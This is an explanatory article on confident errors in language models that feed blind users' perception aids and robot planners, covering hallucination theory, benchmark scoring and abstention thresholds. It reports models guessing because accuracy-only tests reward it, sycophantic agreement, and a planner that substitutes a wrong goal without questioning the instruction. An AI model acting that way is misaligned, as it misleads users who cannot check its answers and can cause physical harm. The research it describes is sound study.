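# Confident errors in language model outputs that feed human perception or control devices

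## From a model's output to a person's senses or a machine's motor

A large language model is a program that developers train on a vast body of writing to predict what text comes next. It can answer questions, summarise documents or write code. Such models sometimes produce statements that are fluent, specific and wrong, and nothing in the wording distinguishes these from correct ones. For someone reading a chat window, the harm is usually a false belief, which a second source may correct. But people now also use these models to describe scenes aloud to blind users, caption speech for deaf users, and write plans or motor commands for robots. In these uses, a wrong output becomes what the person perceives or what the machine does.

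### Words, pictures, sounds and movements as tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as numbers. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the end, and repeats the process. The tokens don't have to represent text, so engineers have extended this process to other signals. A language model that also takes images, sound or video as input is called a *multimodal model*.

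Cui, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniCPM-o 4.5*, describe a model that watches, listens and speaks at the same time. It cuts a picture into slices, encodes each slice as 1,024 tokens and compresses those to 64. It receives sound at 10 tokens a second. The central language model produces only text, at three or four tokens a second, and smaller networks turn that text into a voice. Other designs give sound its own vocabulary. In *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), the language model itself predicts audio tokens, 25 for each second of sound, and a decoder rebuilds the waveform from them. This approach has a drawback, which *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains for models that mix text, images and video in one sequence. Coding a picture as a limited set of symbols discards information before the main network receives it. If the small print on a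 label is lost at that stage, no later step can recover it, but the model still predicts a next token.

A model's output can also encode movement. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, trained a model to answer a camera image and an instruction with a string of integers. The integers give the change in position of a robot's hand along three axes, its rotation about three axes and the opening of the gripper, and one more is used to end the episode. The researchers divided the range of each continuous quantity into 256 equal steps. Their sample string, "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", has seven integers instead of the full eight. Models of this type, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands, are called *vision-language-action models*.

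During a robot task, RT-2's software lets the model choose only from valid action tokens, so the arm can always carry out the output, even if it shouldn't. None of these tokens expresses doubt. The closest is the one that ends the episode, which signals that the task succeeded.

Later designs have partly moved away from action tokens because producing them one at a time is slow and rounding movements to fixed steps reduces precision, as *Diffusion models for robotic manipulation* notes. The system in *ActionX*, for instance, adds a separate "action expert" that outputs continuous values. This makes motion smoother, but a continuous value gives no more indication of uncertainty than a token does.

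### Fluent, wrong and sure

A language model can be fluent and wrong because fluency and truth depend on different things. Spelling and grammar recur throughout the training text, so a model learns them very well. A date of birth that appears there once, or never, can't be inferred from a pattern, but a sentence that states it has the same grammar as one that states a famous date of birth. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three wrong answers that read like glossary entries: "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", "Perfect Guard Group Buy" and the name of an investment fund.

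Each of those answers is a *confident error*, meaning a wrong output with no sign of doubt, or with stated or internal confidence well above its chance of being right.

A *hallucination* is a plausible output that is not supported by the facts or by the image, sound or scene in front of the model. The definition in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* also covers both unfaithfulness to the input and factual error. For perception and control, unfaithfulness to the input is often the more important of the two. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model was asked what was written on a parcel. The video did not show enough to tell, but the model answered "Amazon". That is a good guess about parcels in general, but it gives the user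 no information about the parcel in her hands. If the model had warned her that the label was out of view, its answer would have been a guess rather than a confident error.

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and results. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the standard example of weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. Because calibration describes many outputs taken together, a perfectly calibrated model that is 80% confident is still wrong one time in five, and the confidence figure doesn't show which answers are wrong. A system may also have a usable internal measure of doubt that its text doesn't convey to the reader. The experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' internal confidence with the confidence people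 formed after reading the models' explanations. People's estimates were much further from the models' real accuracy, and on multiple-choice questions they were mostly too high.

*Abstention* means declining to answer or act, or asking for more information, instead of guessing, as in "I can't read the label, please take another photo." It is useful only when warranted. In tests by Karamolegkou and colleagues, one model read a book's title correctly when asked in English, but responded that the same question was unanswerable when asked in Greek. How much doubt should trigger an abstention depends on how serious a mistake would be.

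### The perception path: two medicine boxes

In the perception path, a model's output stands in for sight or hearing, as with spoken image descriptions or live captions for someone who cannot hear the speaker. People use these outputs because they lack the evidence that would expose an error. A hearing viewer can usually tell when a caption does not match the voice, but a deaf viewer has only the caption, which may be grammatical even when it is wrong.

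Older aids did not have this problem to the same degree. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) describes the white cane as an extension of touch. The traveller feels the kerb as soon as the cane meets it. Later electronic aids with distance sensors could report that something stood 80 centimetres ahead, but not what it was. Neither a cane nor a guide dog can read a sign. Multimodal models supply this missing information, which is also what a cane is least able to confirm. A blind participant in *Say It My Way* (2026) described using her cane to check whether an app had located something correctly, and called the arrangement "a tag team effort", but a cane cannot check what an app says about the strength of a tablet.

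*When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) opens with an illustrative scene, not a report of a particular incident, in which a woman with a visual impairment holds two almost identical medicine boxes and asks her phone which one to take. Participants in the diary study *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) did use AI to identify medications and confirm dosages.

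Only a few steps separate the camera from the user's action, and none of them tests the answer. The phone takes a picture, and perhaps a thumb covers the line with the dose or a lamp glares off the foil. An encoder reduces the picture to tokens, and the model produces the most likely continuation of those tokens and the question. If the digits are illegible, the most common dose for that brand may still be a likely continuation. Speech software reads the answer aloud in the same voice it uses for everything, and the user picks the box. In Hildebrandt's account, she fortunately double-checks later and finds that the answer was wrong.

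Live description adds further difficulties. Cui and colleagues' model accepts images of up to 2,240 by 2,240 pixels in ordinary use but only 448 by 448 when it streams, a twenty-fifth of the area, which makes small print much harder to read. It can also comment unprompted, when the user may have no particular reason to be on guard. If the model generates text faster than the voice can speak it, a description that was true when it was generated may be false by the time the listener hears it. Cui and colleagues limit this lag by matching the text produced in each one-second window to roughly the amount of speech that fits into it.

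Trials of related tools have produced medicine errors of this sort. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026) tested a phone app that reads handwritten prescriptions in Bangladesh. The app accepted "Napa" syrup as a morphine solution and issued three false interaction warnings as a result. It accepted wrong matches like this for two of 89 scorable test lines. The app withheld the all-clear when it could not read a line, and asked the user to confirm when it had only a tentative match. Users turned down 18 of 28 such suggestions, but the author who was testing the app also confirmed the muscle relaxant dantrolene for a line that named a brand of the painkiller ketorolac. The confirmation step relied on the user being able to see the handwriting, so a blind user would have had nothing to compare the suggestion with.

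### The control path: a dishwasher that is not there

In the control path, the output becomes a plan or a command for an *actuator*, the part of a device that acts on the world, such as a motor, gripper, valve or pump. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) separates systems whose model produces intermediate guidance, which later stages turn into movement, from systems whose model outputs the raw action. A *planner*, a language model that writes goals or steps for other software to carry out, belongs to the first group, and RT-2 belongs to the second.

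*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies planners built on language models and opens with the example of a household robot told to put the knives in the dishwasher, in a kitchen without one. A camera records the room, and a perception module converts the image into a list of objects, each with its current state and the states it could take. The language model receives this list with the instruction and writes goals in a formal notation. Each goal specifies either the state an object should reach (the lamp is on) or the relation two objects should have (the knives are inside the dishwasher). Planning software breaks the goals into actions and computes the trajectories that the motors follow. If the model writes "dishwasher" into a goal when the list contains none, the planning software and the motors still act on that goal. The robot might leave sharp knives in an empty cabinet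 or try to press buttons on a bare wall.

These physical outcomes are the researchers' projection. Their experiments scored written goals for simulated homes, without running a robot, and used models from 2024 and 2025. One model was told to turn on a washing machine in a scene that contained only a bathroom and a shower, and it set the goal of turning on the shower. Under the definition Chakraborty and colleagues use, this is not a hallucination, because the shower exists, but it is still a confident error. In another case, the instruction was to pick up a cat. The output began with a correct statement that there was no cat and that the goal was out of reach, but it then set a goal of picking up a pair of trousers. A person reading the reply would have caught the problem in the first sentence. Planning software that takes only the goals would go for the trousers, so written doubt helps little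 here unless a downstream component can act on it.

Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a better response when told to pick up a phone in a scene that had a stereo and a bin but no phone. It returned an empty list of goals, the machine-readable equivalent of abstaining.

Both chains leave room for checks, at roughly corresponding points.

| Where a check could sit | Medicine box | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
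| Before the model runs | Test the photo for blur, glare or a missing edge of the label | Compare the object list with a second sensor |
| On the output | Hold back an answer whose estimated chance of being right is too low | Reject any goal that names an object missing from the list |
| Before the act | Barcode scan, sighted helper, pharmacist, second AI tool | Question to the householder; fixed limits on speed and force |

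None of these checks can replace all the others. Comparing the output with the object list would stop the dishwasher goal but pass the shower. It would also pass a dishwasher that the perception module had listed by mistake. For medication labels, participants in *Say It My Way* wanted either sighted confirmation or agreement among several AI tools, but agreement is weaker evidence if every tool works from the same blurred photo. The middle row mostly does not apply to a vision-language-action model, because the output is a set of motor values with no named object to look up. A person could not approve each command either, since the largest version of RT-2 issued one to three a second.

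Speech decoded from the brain involves both perception and control. For someone who can no longer talk, electrodes record brain activity, a decoder estimates the intended sounds or words, and a language model helps choose a likely sentence, which a synthetic voice may then speak. The listener can hear what the person means only through the device, while the person uses the voice as an actuator, so a wrong sentence is presented as theirs. Unlike the woman with the boxes or the robot, the person can check the output against what they meant to say, provided they can see or hear it and have some way to cancel it.

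### The same error on a screen

The reader of a chatbot's answer is better placed to catch an error, because the text stays on the screen and the reader can check it elsewhere before acting on it. But Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its model Claude and found that users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts when the output was a document, an app or a piece of code than in other conversations. Some may have tested the result outside the chat, which the analysis could not cover, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that people check output just because they can.

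A reader with no other source can still check a model's answer by asking again. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot confidently gave three different wrong answers when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Anyone who saw all three would know that at least two were wrong. Someone who hears only the first answer doesn't have this evidence, and a robot that executes the first plan it receives moves before a second plan could reveal an error.

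## Why language models give fluent wrong answers

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In *pretraining*, they train a network to predict text, which produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, they use example conversations, human ratings and automatic scoring to turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. Confident errors begin in pretraining, and post-training often fails to remove them.

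The simplest explanation is that training documents contain mistakes, and a model that imitates the documents will repeat some of them. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but they also prove that, under certain assumptions, a base model would produce errors even if every document it learned from were correct.

### Writing an answer and judging one

The proof relies on a comparison with an easier task. Imagine a program that doesn't have to write anything. It only labels statements as valid or invalid, and its test consists half of true statements from the training text and half of plausible errors, chosen at random. Any language model can double as such a labeller, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. Statements with a probability above some cut-off count as valid, and the rest count as invalid. Kalai and colleagues set the cut-off at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number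 of plausible errors, and prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a statement the model writes is wrong. The misclassification rate is the share of test statements that the same model mislabels when used as a classifier. |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. δ measures calibration as the gap between how often the model's own output lands above the cut-off and how often real training text does.

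The factor of two comes from the two ways a labeller can fail. First, it may accept an error because the model gives that error a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|. Errors together make up half of the test, so each one appears there with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), and the model writes the accepted error at least twice as often as the test contains it. Second, the labeller may reject a true statement because the model gives it too little probability. A calibrated model places about as much total probability below the cut-off as real text does. Very little of this can go to true statements, since there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

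For example, suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates and never abstains. Each date gets 1/365, which is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the labeller rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half of the test. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. Doubling the labeller's 50% error rate and subtracting 1/364 gives a minimum error rate of 99.7% for the model. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

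The bound matters only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, so training would make that change. OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the work reprints a chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining. Reinforcement learning, a post-training method that rewards preferred outputs, then made its calibration worse.

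The bound gives no information for a question with only one possible wrong answer, such as "Is the light green?", because |V|/|E| is at least 1. Kalai and colleagues cover multiple-choice questions with a separate theorem. With two options, the error rate is at least the misclassification rate of the best labeller this type of model could provide, without the doubling.

Both theorems apply to any model that fits a probability distribution to its training examples, including examples that contain images. They do not depend on word-by-word prediction or a particular network design.

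### Facts that appear once

Spelling follows learnable patterns, but obscure dates and names don't. A model can only get such facts right if they were in its training data, so its error rate depends on how many were missing.

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of something not seen before. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species recorded only once, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. Kalai and colleagues apply the same idea to facts. Their *singleton rate* is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

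The number of facts that appear only once in the training data matters because it indicates how many other facts are missing from the data altogether. A model may well reproduce the facts that appear once without error.

The "about" conceals some subtractions. The full theorem, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a million examples, the term in N comes to almost 12 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees errors on less than 8% of questions. With 100 million examples the term falls to about 1.5 points and the guarantee rises to 18%, before subtracting δ in either case. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to the singleton rate, so for facts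 of this kind the estimate is not unduly pessimistic. According to their paper, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship.

The rarity of a fact doesn't explain every error. Chatbots are notorious for inventing references, yet few titles of books and articles should appear only once in the training data, since they recur on web pages, in CVs and in reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

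Language models can also miscount letters. In ten trials described in OpenAI's preprint, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time it was asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as a few fragments, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so it has no direct access to the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. The preprint lists other sources of error, including questions unlike anything in the training data and problems too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

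*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* distinguishes arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, from errors that a model learned from bad data and repeats consistently. In its example of an arbitrary error, a model asked repeatedly for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. Asking again can expose an arbitrary error, but the model will probably repeat a common misconception.

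### Why guessing wins on tests

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise invent something. Most tests discourage this because they give an abstention zero points, the same as a wrong answer. A guess at a stranger's birthday has one chance in 365 of being right, so on average it scores higher than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a grader awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, some answer always has an expected score above zero, so abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the test-taker is.

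They illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on a leaderboard that shows only accuracy, but it gave about twelve more wrong answers for each additional correct one. When both models were instructed to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead did not come from greater knowledge.

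Most influential tests share this flaw. Of ten that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench, which uses real user requests, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, the grading instructions suggest a score of 3 or 4 out of 10 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors. SWE-bench, a programming test, scores a faulty repair the same as an admission that the model could not find a repair. Language models also grade some of the answers, and they sometimes mark a long wrong answer as correct.

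Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so the incentive to reward guessing is real. It is less clear how much of the guessing this incentive explains. The SimpleQA comparison shows that accuracy scores favour a model that guesses, but it does not show that the scores caused o4-mini to guess. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on that test.

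Scoring has also begun to change. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the main index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Accuracy in a test of factual knowledge now makes up 10% of the index, and another 5% depends on how rarely a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, was among the tests that gave no credit for abstaining, but the company's *Decision Index v2.1* includes a multiple-choice version with an option to decline.

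### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Post-training teaches models to decline some questions, and researchers have traced part of the mechanism. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers broke Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity down into *features*, patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts. They could then strengthen or suppress a feature and observe how the answer changed.

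Researchers found a set of "can't answer" features in Claude that are active by default. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features that represent a known person suppress this default, and the model answers. The name "Michael Batkin" is unfamiliar, so the default stays on and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude replied quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

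The same thing can happen without interference. If the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the familiar name may still suppress the refusal, and the model then produces a plausible answer. For example, when asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When the researchers strongly suppressed the features for familiar names and known answers, Claude declined to answer.

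This fits the statistical account well. A well-known person's name may appear thousands of times in the training text, while a particular detail about them appears once or never. So the model can recognise the subject of a question without having the answer.

The recognition signal seems to originate in pretraining. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports an earlier experiment in which researchers found patterns in a base model for familiar and unfamiliar athletes, films and other subjects. By manipulating these patterns in the chat version of the model, they could make it refuse questions about subjects it recognised, or invent details about subjects it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

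Both studies manipulated the models directly, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation between internal activity and wrong answers. But Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short questions, and that some of the patterns may be artefacts of the tools. The examples also come from text. Recognising a familiar medicine box might suppress a refusal in the same way when the dose is illegible, but these experiments did not test that.

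### What a picture adds

A model can go wrong in three more ways when it answers a question about a photograph. The visual encoding may lose the relevant detail, patterns the model learned from text may outweigh the picture, or the question may contain a false assumption.

Kalai and colleagues give a text example that shows why losing detail is so damaging. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s, predicts each word from the two words before it. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of", or the same sentence beginning with "He", it uses only "out of", so it can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

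Photographs can become indistinguishable in the same way. If photographs of a box marked 5 mg and a box marked 50 mg produce identical tokens after compression, the model cannot tell them apart. When the two boxes are equally common, a language model of any size that has to name a dose will be wrong at least half the time.

When some detail survives, the answer depends on how the model combines that detail with its *language prior*, meaning what it expects from patterns in text alone. Suppose a brand's 5 mg tablet is nine times as common in the training text as its 50 mg tablet, and a blurred photograph fits "50 mg" three times as well as "5 mg". The combined odds are three to one in favour of 5 mg. This is sound reasoning from weak evidence and gives the right answer for most boxes, but it fails on the unusual box, where the user most needs the label read. Speech decoders have the same problem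 with unusual sentences.

A model sometimes gives the usual answer to a question even when the picture clearly shows that answer is wrong. One likely reason is that many questions about pictures have a usual answer, so a model can do well in training without relying much on the picture.

In *The model student*, a study of GPT-4 on graduate biomedical exams, researchers asked the model to describe a figure from a particular scientific paper. In 10 of 25 attempts, it described a figure that did not exist, and the contents varied between attempts. In the other 15, it asked for a description of the figure or replied that it could not provide one, which suggests that it had no image to work from. The result shows that a model can fluently invent visual content, and suggests how much detail a prior can supply by itself. It does not show how often a prior overrides an image the model has received,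 and GPT-4 is several generations old.

The wording of a question can also encourage a wrong answer. "What does the label say?" presupposes that the label is visible and legible, and the text most likely to follow is the text of a label. Post-training may strengthen the effect. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that training on human feedback makes models more helpful but also encourages *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users and avoid contradicting them. That account concerns text conversations, so applying it to pictures is an inference. Sycophancy would help explain why the household planner in Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, told to turn on a washing machine that wasn't there, set a goal for the shower instead of questioning the instruction.

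A tester can often separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If a sharper or closer photograph corrects the answer, the original probably lost the detail. If the answer stays the same when the tester substitutes a blank image, it came from the language prior. If the model gives a dose when asked what the label says, but answers "no" when asked whether the label is legible, the first question probably caused the error by assuming the label was legible.

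### Whether wrong answers are inevitable

The preprint by Kalai and his co-authors rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable. OpenAI's researchers point out that a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered only what it covers and responded "I don't know" to everything else. Some readers have nonetheless taken the preprint's mathematics as proof that the problem has no solution. Illinois Tech's guide for university students, *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, states that "LLM hallucinations are inevitable" and cites the preprint.

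Their theorem allows for this through the term δ, which is large when a model's output no longer resembles the text it learned from. If δ is large, a model that abstains whenever it is unsure can have a very low error rate. People who write about a birthday usually know the date, so "I don't know" is rare in such text. A base model has to imitate that text, but an assistant doesn't, and post-training is partly meant to move the model away from it.

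The theorems also assume that the training data contain no errors and that users' questions come in the same mix as the questions in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where either assumption fails. The singleton theorem adds the assumption that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. Birthdays come close to this, but many facts are partly predictable. A person's name, for example, gives some indication of where they come from. The singleton rate could overstate the errors for such facts.

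The meaning of "true" is also narrower than it appears. *Innovation* (2026) examines the framework that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, from which the later work grew. In that framework, a statement is a fact if the source of the training documents could produce it. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia lacks would count as a hallucination. The later theorems divide statements directly into valid ones and errors, but they assess each answer only against the question, so they can't account for the misunderstanding when a user asks about a landline and the model assumes a mobile phone. They also treat all errors as equally serious, so a birthday wrong by one day counts as much as a tenfold overdose.

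The preprint is right that a model can, in principle, avoid an error by declining to answer. But it also cites theoretical work by two other groups showing that, for broad classes of languages, models that generalise beyond their training examples must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The program with the database avoids errors because it can answer so little. A general assistant also needs a reliable sign that it lacks an answer, and in the Karpathy example such a sign fails. Web search helps with missing facts, but it may find nothing useful, and it won't correct a miscounted letter or a misread label.

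### How often current models guess

Measurements suggest that developers have considerable control over guessing. The most direct ones come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge that originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Since October 2026, Artificial Analysis has used a 3,000-question version that leaves out questions that had become too easy.

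The test reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it lacks the right answer, not how often it is wrong overall.

| Model and setting | When reported | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
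| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | December 2026 | 4% |

The GPT-6.2 Astra figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the other October figures come from the company's article on the Gemini 4 Carbon release. The December figure is from the current leaderboard, where Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort have the lowest rates.

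The share of wrong answers depends on the denominator, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 shows. It has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is about 13% of the questions it answered, but roughly 57% of those it did not answer correctly. Rounding in the published figures could move the 57% by several points. A weaker model could have a far lower hallucination rate and still be less useful, because it declined most of the questions. The tiny model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of only 8%, the next lowest after the two Gemini models. This is consistent with OpenAI's example of a question in Māori, which a small model that has learned no Māori can simply decline, while a model that has learned some must estimate how likely its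 answer is to be right.

The rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. It was 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, and 38 points lower for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the improvement did not reduce accuracy. These four results predate the current version of the test, so they can't be compared directly with the figures in the table or used to conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did. But falls of about 40 points are hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining permanently sets the rate of guessing.

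The test measures recall of facts, so a low rate is only indirect evidence of how a model will handle a blurred label or a cluttered room. A model may decline to answer an obscure legal question but still state a dose it cannot read, because detecting a gap in what it has learned is a different task from detecting that a photograph lacks the answer.

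## How the cost of an error changes when a model should answer

How sure a model should be before it answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym, which may embarrass someone who repeats it, with a wrong capacity limit for an elevator, which may lead someone to overload it. A 90% chance of being right is plenty for the acronym but probably too low for the elevator. A simple scoring rule can express the required confidence as a number.

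### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the *error penalty*. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the *confidence threshold*, t. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive it the same way in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input.

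| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Highest acceptable chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 75% | 1 in 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 99 | 99% | 1 in 100 |

Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% requires a tenfold cut in the chance of error, from 10% to 1%. If errors carry no penalty (L = 0), the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. Accuracy scores create this incentive.

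Researchers use different scoring scales for the same rule. Kalai and colleagues mostly give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention, because they find that version easier to understand. If an abstention scores 0.75, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 0 for an abstention, 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85. The best decision is the same on both scales, but the scores are not directly comparable.

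Choosing L is harder than computing t. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, suggest a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. They also consider the time needed to verify an answer, which ranges from milliseconds for trivia to hours for a formal proof. Their penalties are examples, not estimates of real harm. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's published guidance for its models, as of December 2025, ranked a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Every positive value of L fits that ranking, so the ranking doesn't determine a threshold.

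A single question may also need more than one value of L. Overstating an elevator's capacity is more dangerous than understating it. An answer about a medicine box may include both a brand name, where a mistake might be harmless, and a dose, where a mistake might cause harm. The model could then give the brand name and abstain on the dose.

### Stating the penalty in the question

A test can subtract points for errors without disclosing this to the model. Kalai and colleagues propose *open-rubric* tests, which state the scoring in the prompt so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when they do. OpenAI's preprint adds that developers will struggle to agree on the right threshold for answering if tests leave it unstated.

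Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without scoring instructions and then with the rule for L = 0, 1, 3 or 9. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains, except at L = 0, where the instructions forbade abstention and the model picked the better of its two answers.

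The mean scores for Gemini 3 Pro were as follows.

| Scoring | Without the consistency check | With the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| L = 0, not stated | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| L = 1, not stated | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| L = 0, stated | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| L = 1, stated | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The top row is ordinary accuracy. The consistency check lowers it by ten points, so a developer who looked only at that row would reject a method that reduces errors. When the prompt included the scoring rules, the check improved all four models' results at every penalty.

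Without the consistency check, stating the penalty raised Gemini's score at L = 1 only slightly, from 0.43 to 0.46, but raised Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. At L = 3 and L = 9, they all scored below zero without the check, lower than a program would score by answering "I don't know" to every question.

Moon reprints Gemini's scores, which were −0.05 at L = 3 and −1.50 at L = 9. At L = 9, a model that gets 60% of the questions right scores −1.50 if it gets about 23% wrong. Gemini had the best score of the four models at L = 3 and the worst at L = 9, so the choice of model can depend on the penalty.

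Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not intend a controlled comparison. They also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A woman who asks her phone which box to take won't add that a mistake would be 99 times as bad as a right answer is good. An app built to read medicine labels could add a penalty to the prompt for her. A general assistant would have to judge the stakes from the photo and the question. Kalai and colleagues point out that tests that leave the penalty unstated could measure this skill, although different harms are hard to quantify.

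### Whether models follow a stated threshold

In other experiments, models responded less to a stated penalty for errors. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and also saw almost no change, even after they told the models to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer.

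The wording of a prompt can affect how often a model abstains more than the confidence threshold stated in it. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on 500 factual questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on an average of 20% of the questions. Moon then added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", and the average rose to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly reduced abstention, by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Without the line, one model made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as declining at a lenient threshold and then answering at a stricter one.

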